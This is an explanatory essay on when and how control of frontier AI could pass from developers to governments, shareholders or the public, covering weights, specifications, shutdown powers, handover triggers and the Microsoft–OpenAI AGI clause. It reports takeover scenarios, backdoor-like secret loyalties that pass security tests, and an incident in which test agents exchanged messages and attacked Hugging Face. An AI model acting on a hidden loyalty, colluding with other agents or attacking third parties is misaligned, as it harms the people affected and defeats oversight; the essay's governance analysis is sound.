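# Handing over control of advanced AI: when and how it could pass from a developer to the public

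## What does a developer control, and to whom could it pass?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their executives and directors decide what those systems may do, who may use them and when to withdraw them. A handover is the transfer of some or all of that authority to people outside the company. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI system and holds the files needed to run it. The recipient is whoever takes over authority from the developer, such as a national government, several governments together, the company's shareholders or the public.

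Some developers have proposed something similar. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of the American company behind ChatGPT. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system able to do most or all economically valuable human work, though definitions differ. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that major governments might set up a project to absorb the existing efforts, and that an international authority should inspect the most powerful systems. They also wanted people around the world to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI systems, but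 said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

These proposals would transfer different kinds of control. A joint project would take over building the systems. An inspectorate would leave the building to companies but restrict what they release. A public decision on defaults would affect only how the systems behave. Any argument about when control should pass depends on which kind of control is being transferred.

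### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training sets. A computer feeds the model text, the model predicts what comes next, and a procedure adjusts the weights in whatever direction would have improved the prediction. In later rounds, the developer rewards the answers and actions it wants to see more of. In the Persuasion interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described this as tuning trillions of knobs trillions of times. He argued that engineers understand the tuning but not the result. When a model misbehaves, they have no faulty line of code to find and correct.

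A model's weights are a file that can be copied like any other, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. But a government that took possession of the weights could not tell from the file what the model will do.

Computing power means specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to run them. Developers rent much of it, and use it both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. These include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Suppliers also hold shares in Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom, which supplies it with equipment and offers financing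 to help it pay the rent, bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A developer's control of its computing power therefore depends largely on contracts with the owners of the machines, one of which, Google, trains competing models.

A model specification is a developer's document setting out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. It covers what the model should refuse, what it should do by default, and which defaults a business customer or an individual user may change. The specification affects the model's weights only through training, when the developer uses it to write and grade training examples. The resulting model follows it more or less closely. A recipient who won the right to rewrite the specification would still need someone with the weights and computing power to train the model on the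 changes, and tests to check whether the training had worked.

### The powers inside "control"

Control over a frontier model comes to at least seven powers:

- custody of the weights
- the decision to train a successor
- the content of the model specification
- the decision to deploy the model at all
- the choice of who gets access, and on what terms
- the power to shut the model down
- the claim on the profits

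A developer usually starts with all seven, which is why a single word seems to do. Contracts and company charters already pull them apart.

Custody of a model means holding a copy and guarding it. A company can have extensive rights to use a model but little say over its future. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that, under the terms as of October 2025, Microsoft would keep a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to its models through 2032, including any human-level system OpenAI might build. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held the right to appoint the company's directors.

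Training a successor model takes data, training code, reserved chips, and staff who remember which experiments failed, none of which come with a copy of the weights. Of a developer's powers, the power to decide on that training also keeps its value longest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' own announcements, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of that month. A recipient with full control of the October models, but no say over their successors, would have held the previous generation by the end of November.

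Deciding whether to release a model (deployment) is separate from deciding who may use which version (access). According to Transformer, the October 2025 terms gave OpenAI's foundation a veto over new releases. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with different rules for access. Anyone can pay for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to enterprise customers through a security product and to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Anthropic sets the criteria for those programmes and decides who meets them.

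Shutting a model down can be an emergency measure or a routine one. TecAdmin lists the retirement date for Fable 5.2 as "not before 9 November 2027". The vendor chose that date, and customers who have built businesses on the model have no vote on it. Whether the shutdown is routine or an emergency, whoever has the power to order it can shut down only the copies they can reach.

The claim on profits is the easiest to separate from the rest, because company law has long dealt with that separation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its document for offering shares to the public, provides for a founders' share with 50.1% of the general votes and no claim on profits, and for another class with a full claim on profits and almost no votes.

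### The possible recipients

Users are the easiest group for a developer to pass control to. OpenAI's 2023 statement held that, within wide bounds, individual users should have a lot of control over how their AI behaves. Each user would then control part of the specification, for their own use. Paying for the service gives them no further control. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) argues that buying shares also leaves decisions on safety, access and acceptable use largely with those who already make them.

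A developer can pass control of a model to everyone at once by publishing open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Shareholders receive profits and, if their shares carry enough votes, can choose the directors.

A national government could take over anything from a small part of a developer's control to all of it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a small part. He wants any state stake to sit in a ring-fenced public fund with capped or suspended votes and no power to direct what models produce. The public would share in the gains, while independent regulators and courts would make and enforce the rules. A state could instead take full control by seizing or buying a developer outright, which Kalash thinks is unlikely in most democracies.

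The 2023 statement offers a light and a heavy design for control by a group of countries. In the light design, an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems above a certain capability, require audits and restrict deployment, but let each country define what an AI may say. The heavy design is the joint project. Finally, if control passed to citizens collectively, they would set the bounds and defaults by some democratic procedure and oversee deployment.

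Each route has many variants, and the table covers a simple version of each. "Passes" means the recipient takes the power, and "stays" means the developer keeps it. "Shared" means the recipient and the developer (or the developer's other owners) each hold part of it. "Indirect" means the recipient chooses the directors who exercise it.

| Recipient and route | Weights | Next model | Specification | Deployment | Access | Shutdown | Profits |
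|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, through settings on a hosted model | stays | stays | shared | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Everyone, through open weights (published model only) | passes | stays | passes | passes | passes | lost to all | shared |
| Shareholders without votes | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | shared |
| Shareholders with a majority of votes for the board | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | shared |
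| National government, passive stake | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | shared |
| National government, full takeover | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Group of countries, inspecting authority | stays | shared | stays | shared | shared | stays | stays |
| Group of countries, joint project | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | negotiable |
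| Citizens, deciding on bounds and defaults | stays | stays | shared | shared | stays | stays | stays |

The ways of handing over control that include the most people tend to transfer the fewest powers. Users and citizens get some say in how a model behaves, but the developer still decides what to build. When all of the developer's powers are transferred, they go to a state or a small group of states, which may be no easier for the public to steer than a company. Open weights are an exception, because they give most of the powers over one model to anyone with a large enough computer.

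### A worked case: publishing the weights and keeping the methods

A company could publish the weights of its current model but keep its training data, training code and the larger model it is halfway through building.

Custody has moved in the sense that the company is now one of thousands of holders. Control over deployment has also moved, since a hospital, a rival firm or a foreign ministry can use the model without asking. So has control over access, because each holder decides whom to serve. The specification now applies only to the company's own hosted version, and anyone with modest computing power and some skill can retrain a copy to follow different rules. Most individuals, however, lack the hardware to run a very large model. They will use it through another company's service, on that company's terms, but they can now choose between several hosts.

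Once a company has released a model's weights openly, it can switch off its own service and each holder can delete their copy, but no one can shut down every copy, so the release is irreversible. Other firms can profit from selling access to the model if the licence allows it, and the company's owners keep their claim on whatever the company itself earns.

After a company publishes a model's weights, it still controls the next model. It alone decides how capable the successor will be, what specification it will have, and whether to publish it too. Outsiders can build on the published weights and may learn a good deal from them, so the company's lead could shrink. But if the company keeps the successor closed, the public has full use only of the older model, while the company has the same seven powers over the new, better one. A developer can repeat this with every generation and always have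 sole control of its strongest system.

### Who holds the powers in late 2026

Developers hold nearly every form of control over the leading models. TecAdmin's roundup covers eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November 2026, and outsiders cannot download any of them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of its board, and that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The article also quotes the company's filing, which warns that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation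 appoints every director of the commercial company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and it held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The companies set up the trust and the foundation themselves, so it is debatable whether power held by either body has left the developer. Governments exert influence from outside through export controls, procurement, subsidies and the allocation of computing power. Kalash counts these as the beginnings of nationalisation, which uses the word broadly, since none of them by itself gives a government custody of a model or the right to write its specification.

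### The other meaning of "handover"

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used "handover" in a different sense when he wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he found with Claude's help. Wang took it as the clearest sign of a significant change, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He expected AI systems to automate AI research and then improve themselves, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nothing constrained it.

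A handover in Wang's sense takes authority away from people, while the kind discussed here moves it from some people to others. Either can happen without the other. A company could keep all seven powers and let its AI systems run the research with nobody checking, and a government that took over the company could do the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. People could remain in control in that sense even if one company kept all seven powers.

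The two questions are connected in practice because somebody has to impose the limits. Wang wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all developers, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. That request leaves the decision to train a successor with the companies. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to this, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Wang had not committed Meta to slowing down or asked the government to intervene. Fithian proposed to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China, and he accepted that this meant "taking power out of industry leaders' hands" and letting democratic government set the agenda. He sees handing control to democratic government as the way to prevent a handover to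 AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in the same article, denied that superintelligence is coming and said the danger lies in the people who control the software. If she is right, the only handover to consider is from one group of people to another.

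## Why would a developer give up control, and why might it refuse?

Some researchers think that whoever builds the first AGI could end up governing the world, even without planning to. If so, outsiders would have to secure a handover beforehand, because they couldn't insist on one afterwards. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could prepare for very advanced AI, sets out the reasoning in *AGI and World Government* (2026). It published the note as unfinished work and describes the recommendations as weakly held.

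### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The argument assumes that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It then has four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI must decide what the model specification says. By default the project's governing board settles unclear cases and can amend the text, so the board controls how the AGI and its successors behave.
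2. AGI sets off an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Superintelligence follows quickly.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, unless those rivals act fast.
4. The project then decides what happens to everyone else. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the weights or passing them to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

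Forethought suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project depends on outsiders. A slow explosion would give rivals time to respond, and a project that still relied on other companies for chips would need their continued cooperation. Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule out an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project.

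If one project might govern the world, it matters how many people have a say in it. Forethought compares the options in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented gains eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions, roughly the population of a group of democracies, to all eight billion people gains about one. On this measure, avoiding one-person rule matters far more than including every country.

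Counting in powers of ten gives the step from one person to ten the same weight as the step from a hundred million to a billion. Forethought uses the comparison to measure the variety of moral views, and for that it makes sense, because the billionth person probably holds views that someone else already holds. It is a poor measure of fairness, because each of the billions left out has the same complaint. The comparison also depends on people having a say in what their government does, which is true only while they can remove it. Even with these limits, it is a strong argument against company control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, and seven people are about seven orders of magnitude short of a hundred million.

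### Is an intelligence explosion under way?

The first step matches current practice fairly well, because developers already write the specifications. But if alignment failed badly, the board would not control the AGI either, and the danger would be the handover to AI that Wang described.

The second step is a forecast, and the available measurements do not yet support it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An explosion should make the score rise faster and faster. The steady rise suggests that no explosion had begun in the period measured, but it is weak evidence about the future, because an explosion would begin only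 when AI systems do much of the research themselves.

### How long does a lead last?

The third step needs a leader whose rivals cannot catch up in time. Ajeya Cotra explains how a small lead could become a large one in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Planned Obsolescence, June 2026). She accepts that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will contain far more progress.

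Epoch AI's trend gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points. If research went ten times faster (a number chosen only for illustration), the same lead would amount to 35 points, more than the gain of about 25 points from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to its GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

Cotra thinks the only AI that could defend anyone against a leading company's AI might belong to that same company. Police and armed forces would then depend on the company's AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could instead keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

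So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures count models, so they understate how long a company stays ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company replaced it with its own o1, which kept OpenAI on top for 194 days in all. Epoch AI's scores and release dates also put OpenAI ahead from April to November 2025, with a series of four models. But the leads are often tiny. Anthropic and OpenAI were practically level in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a margin of error of several points on each score.

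The index also leaves out most unreleased models. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and Epoch AI's data include an early version without a score. A lead of the kind Cotra fears could therefore exist for some time without appearing in the ranking.

Epoch AI's finding is compatible with Cotra's argument, since she starts from the same short leads and asks how much advantage they would give if progress were much faster. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year is compatible with it too. That lead gave OpenAI no power over any government, but AI was not yet speeding up research much. Better evidence against her argument would be that rivals catch up sooner as research speeds up, perhaps by learning from the leader's products, or that a shortage of computing power holds back the leader as much as everyone else.

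### Would a government step in first?

Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more military force, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. A reader called Linch similarly commented on Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch did not find this reassuring, since the executive branch might then control both the goals of frontier models and their release.

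The US government has already tried to coerce a developer. In February 2026 the Department of War, the country's defence ministry, was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says the department threatened to make Anthropic change its terms of service by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of measures and argues that governments can intervene long before they resort to it.

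A state that goes this far over terms of service would be unlikely to ignore a company that was becoming a military power. It is less certain that the state would act in time, because officials may not know about a system that a company uses only internally. If the armed forces already depend on the company's AI, as in Cotra's scenario, the threat of force is also much weaker. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from releasing models either. Epoch AI lists three new ones between April and June 2026.

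Government intervention could make the original problem worse by creating a stronger leader. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Merging the American developers into one national project would leave that project without its closest rivals and months ahead of the next country. By Cotra's reasoning, an intelligence explosion would widen that gap too. Forethought points out that other countries could respond by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. It also expects that a government that intervened late would act hastily and without other countries, and it would prefer a coalition of democracies to be in place from the start under a temporary agreement.

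### The argument from consent

Even if no company could overpower a state, people who bear the risks of AI might deserve a say in it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

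A company could share the benefits of advanced AI with the public while still making every decision itself. An argument for sharing control therefore has to rest on other principles, such as consent, political participation and accountability, which Bostrom and colleagues list as widely valued in government. Companies have little experience of meeting such standards. Forethought notes that corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, and that a company's largest shareholders probably represent a small fraction of society.

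Consent may also become harder to obtain. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of their own. A public vote for a company's plans would mean little if the company's AI had run the campaign, which is a reason to ask people early.

They also argue from self-interest. They say most people would rather have certain control of their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control of one life on average, so preferring the first shows an aversion to gambling with power. Someone who does not know which company or country will win the AI race should therefore want power to be widely distributed.

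The case for giving the public a direct say depends on the size of the risk. Companies sell many products that affect strangers without asking them, and societies usually respond with safety rules and liability law. The case for going further is much stronger if the harm could be worldwide and permanent. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive, so a reader who rejects that assumption, as Prescod-Weinstein does, has less reason to go beyond ordinary regulation.

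### The argument from coups

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty that passed security tests and took effect after the military adopted it. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Bostrom and colleagues had already argued that, after a seizure of power, automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite.

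A company's main safeguard against its chief executive is the board. Forethought doubts that this safeguard would work, because a chief executive with AGI could outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them.

The coup argument counts against concentrated control of any kind, so it supports dividing the powers rather than giving them all to a government. A president who received all of them would have the same opportunities for a coup. Under a division of powers, whoever writes the specification cannot also decide alone who uses the strongest model or who inspects it.

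Cotra proposes two measures, both checked by a third party. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, which would end their exclusive access. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls against secret changes. This second measure would limit what a company could put in its specification. Owners would keep their companies under both measures. The second measure depends on inspectors being able to detect a hidden loyalty, which they cannot do by reading the weights, and on whoever is attempting the coup not controlling the law.

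### The case for keeping control

A developer may believe the recipient would be less careful or less well-intentioned than it is. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes this objection to a US state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere and might not stay under democratic control even at home. He cites the Manhattan Project, which only a handful of congressional leaders knew about. Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Global bodies have weaknesses too. Bostrom considers many of them slow, and Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern.

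These are good reasons to reject particular recipients. They do not show that a developer is safer, since a company excludes even more people and each developer is judging its own trustworthiness. A better argument favors leaving control with somebody who can act quickly. Bostrom and colleagues think that if a cheap technology could destroy humanity, it might help for some actor to have a large enough lead to stop the technology from spreading. But that actor could also abuse its lead, and the argument doesn't require the actor to be a company.

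Wider access can also spread dangerous abilities. Cotra notes that AI systems can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, and someone who gets such a system before the flaws are fixed could exploit them. This is a serious objection to publishing weights and to Cotra's proposal that companies sell whatever they use internally. It applies much less to having a public body decide on releases, because that body can take over the decision without anyone receiving a copy of the model.

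Investors may stay away if they expect a government to seize what they have paid for. Bostrom therefore wants governments to promise not to nationalise AI companies or impose confiscatory taxes. He also favours wide international share ownership, partly because it would give powerful people a stake in preventing seizure. The risk matters to companies that must commit to paying for computing power years ahead, as Anthropic has done. But people bought Anthropic's public shares knowing they would have almost no influence over the company, which suggests investors will accept losing control if they keep their claim on the profits. They would still worry about a new controller that could block a profitable release, so they would want to know in advance when it could block one and what compensation they would receive.

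Adam Thierer raises the broadest objections in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that officials had discussed federal stakes with developers. Thierer rejects outright nationalisation and partial stakes, and prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

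Thierer's economic argument is that competition reveals which ideas work. If the government co-owned companies, officials would have to pick the winners, and companies would compete for political favour. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares in the United States. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that the industry's hold on it was so entrenched that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer also fears that state direction would make the United States lose its technological lead.

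The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index support his view that the industry is competitive. But his argument depends on that competition lasting, and Forethought and Cotra fear that an intelligence explosion would end it. His alternative is also vulnerable to regulatory capture, since general rules need a regulator too. Epoch AI's figures confirm the American lead, but they cannot show how much of it is due to private ownership. People who want AI development to slow down, such as Fithian, would not consider every loss of speed a drawback.

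Thierer's argument about liberty is harder to answer. He warns that a government with a stake in AI companies could influence what their models say. He notes that Brendan Carr, chairman of the US communications regulator, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* raises the same worry about state-built models, which might give more weight to one newspaper or another depending on who is in power.

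This is a strong reason not to let a government write the specification. It is a weaker objection to a public fund with no say over what models produce, such as the one Kalash recommends, though a later government might try to remove that limit. Private companies also decide what their models will say. Users who object can switch to a competitor, but that protection disappears if one company pulls far ahead.

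### What a developer stands to gain or lose

A developer that expects the government to intervene eventually might agree to a handover early, because it can negotiate better terms then than during a crisis. Sharing could also make the developer safer. Forethought warns that countries left out of a leading project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or even attack it. It says they would have less reason to do so if they received large benefits and believable promises about their sovereignty.

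A developer would probably find it easier to share money than authority. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A company that owned much of such an economy could be generous at little cost to itself. Sharing authority is a bigger concession, because a recipient with a veto can stop the project the company cares about most. Developers therefore have reason to offer the public a share of the profits while keeping control of decisions.

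Competition makes it risky for a developer to give up authority when its rivals have not. Bostrom observes that when one company declines to make a harmful product, another may make it instead. Similarly, a company that waits for outside approval could be overtaken by a rival that doesn't wait, and recent leads have lasted only weeks. The leaders of each company may also sincerely believe that the other would be less careful.

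An agreement that binds all the leading developers would avoid this problem, and close competition makes such an agreement more attractive. While the developers are nearly level, none knows who will win, so each can treat shared control as insurance against losing. Once one developer is clearly ahead, it no longer needs the insurance and has more to give up. Developers are therefore most likely to agree before anyone has a large lead, and the agreement has to be hard for the eventual leader to break.

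## At what stage should control pass?

Developers could agree on a handover while none of them is far ahead and carry it out years later. Their agreement would need a trigger, an event or measurement chosen beforehand that starts the handover. A trigger is useful only if people outside the developer can tell that it has happened, nobody can easily fake or postpone it, and it leaves enough time to finish the handover.

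### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can observe it | Who can manipulate it | How late it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The developer, and any assessors it admits | The developer, by choosing the tests and when to run them | After the system exists |
| Revenue or profit | Owners, auditors and tax authorities | The developer, through its spending and the timing of sales | After customers have paid, and possibly never for a system used only in-house |
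| An expert panel's verdict | The panel, from evidence the developer supplies | Whoever picks the members or writes the definition | After the evidence is in and the panel has deliberated |
| A fixed date | Everyone | The parties, by renegotiating | Possibly years too early or too late |
| An outside event | Often the public | Anyone able to hide, stage or exaggerate it | Usually after some harm |

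OpenAI has proposed something close to a capability trigger. In their essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it regards as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model has a perplexity of 10, its predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

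Perplexity can be measured exactly, but a developer can improve the score by training on text that resembles the test, and no value corresponds to a specific dangerous skill. OpenAI would also use other evaluations. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the criteria for the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal would delay a developer's next step, but the developer would still control that step. A handover plan could use the same measurements to decide when control should pass to the public.

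Outsiders would need a way to check whether a capability trigger had been met. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. For a capability trigger, assessors would also need a mandate to test what the strongest internal model can do, and the right to publish their results.

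Even with such assessors, nobody can test a model before it is trained. An alternative is to measure the calculations that training requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors who can monitor the chips could detect such a run in advance. But developers keep learning to get more capability from the same number of calculations, so the limit would have to fall over time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ by the figures the paper uses, so a trigger set at the upper limit would already have been met.

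Profit is easier to check because auditors already examine it. But a company can keep its profit low for years by spending everything on computing power. It can also use its best system only in-house, as in Cotra's scenario, and might never set off a profit trigger.

An expert panel can weigh evidence that no single test captures, but it depends on the developer to provide that evidence. Setting a date in advance avoids this dependence. However, progress may be faster or slower than the parties expected, and a developer that knows the date can rush its most important decisions through beforehand.

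An outside event can reveal something the developer has missed. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but the company did not understand the significance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. In July, agents from those tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. Hugging Face could see that something had happened without any access to OpenAI. But the harm had already occurred, and a handover that starts during a crisis leaves little time to choose the recipient or negotiate the terms.

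### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

The best-documented attempt to write such a trigger into a contract is a clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected its successive wordings. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

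That made a lot of money depend on the meaning of "AGI". OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The general idea is clear, but a judge could not tell from this definition how to measure "most", or how much human help an autonomous system may receive.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test, which Willison quotes from a TechCrunch summary. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

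The test protected Microsoft well, because Microsoft's rights would lapse only once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they could claim. But it was a poor test of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion in profit by selling a modest assistant to a billion people, while a system that surpassed human researchers might earn little if its owner never sold it. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about how much OpenAI's systems would earn.

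In October 2025 the companies changed the process. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A positive verdict would have had three main effects:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to host it on the Azure cloud for other software developers, would end.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
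- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The verdict therefore mattered much less than under the original clause, because fixed dates now governed the most valuable rights. The panel could also act only after OpenAI declared AGI. Nothing in the announcement let the panel raise the question itself, so OpenAI still decided when to start the process. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare early and Microsoft had one to resist, which explains why they wanted a third party to judge.

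On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. According to OpenAI (2026), it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products keeps its end date but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both conclude that the clause no longer applies. However, the announcement is only a summary and does not explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

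In less than seven years the companies used or considered a definition of capability, a profit test and an expert verdict before settling on fixed dates. OpenAI cited simplicity and predictability. Both companies were well advised and knew the technology from the inside, yet they preferred a date to an argument about whether AGI had arrived. A public body would have to win that argument with less information.

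If the clause had taken effect, Microsoft would have lost rights and OpenAI would have been free of obligations to its largest partner. This would have given OpenAI more control and transferred nothing to the public. Any public benefit would have depended on what OpenAI and its nonprofit did with that freedom.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter also contains a promise that would require OpenAI to give up control. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

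This trigger's main advantage over a test score or a profit figure is that it depends on a forecast, so it could fire before AGI exists. But OpenAI both makes the forecast and judges whether the other project is safe enough to deserve help. Leaders who believe their own company is the most careful will rarely find that a rival qualifies. The promise also would not involve the public, because it would concentrate the work in another developer.

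The forecast may no longer be the main obstacle. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in an interview he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, a rival only a few months behind would probably have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could still say that it expects to finish first, or that the rival does not meet its standard of safety. Nobody outside the company has a stated role in deciding either point.

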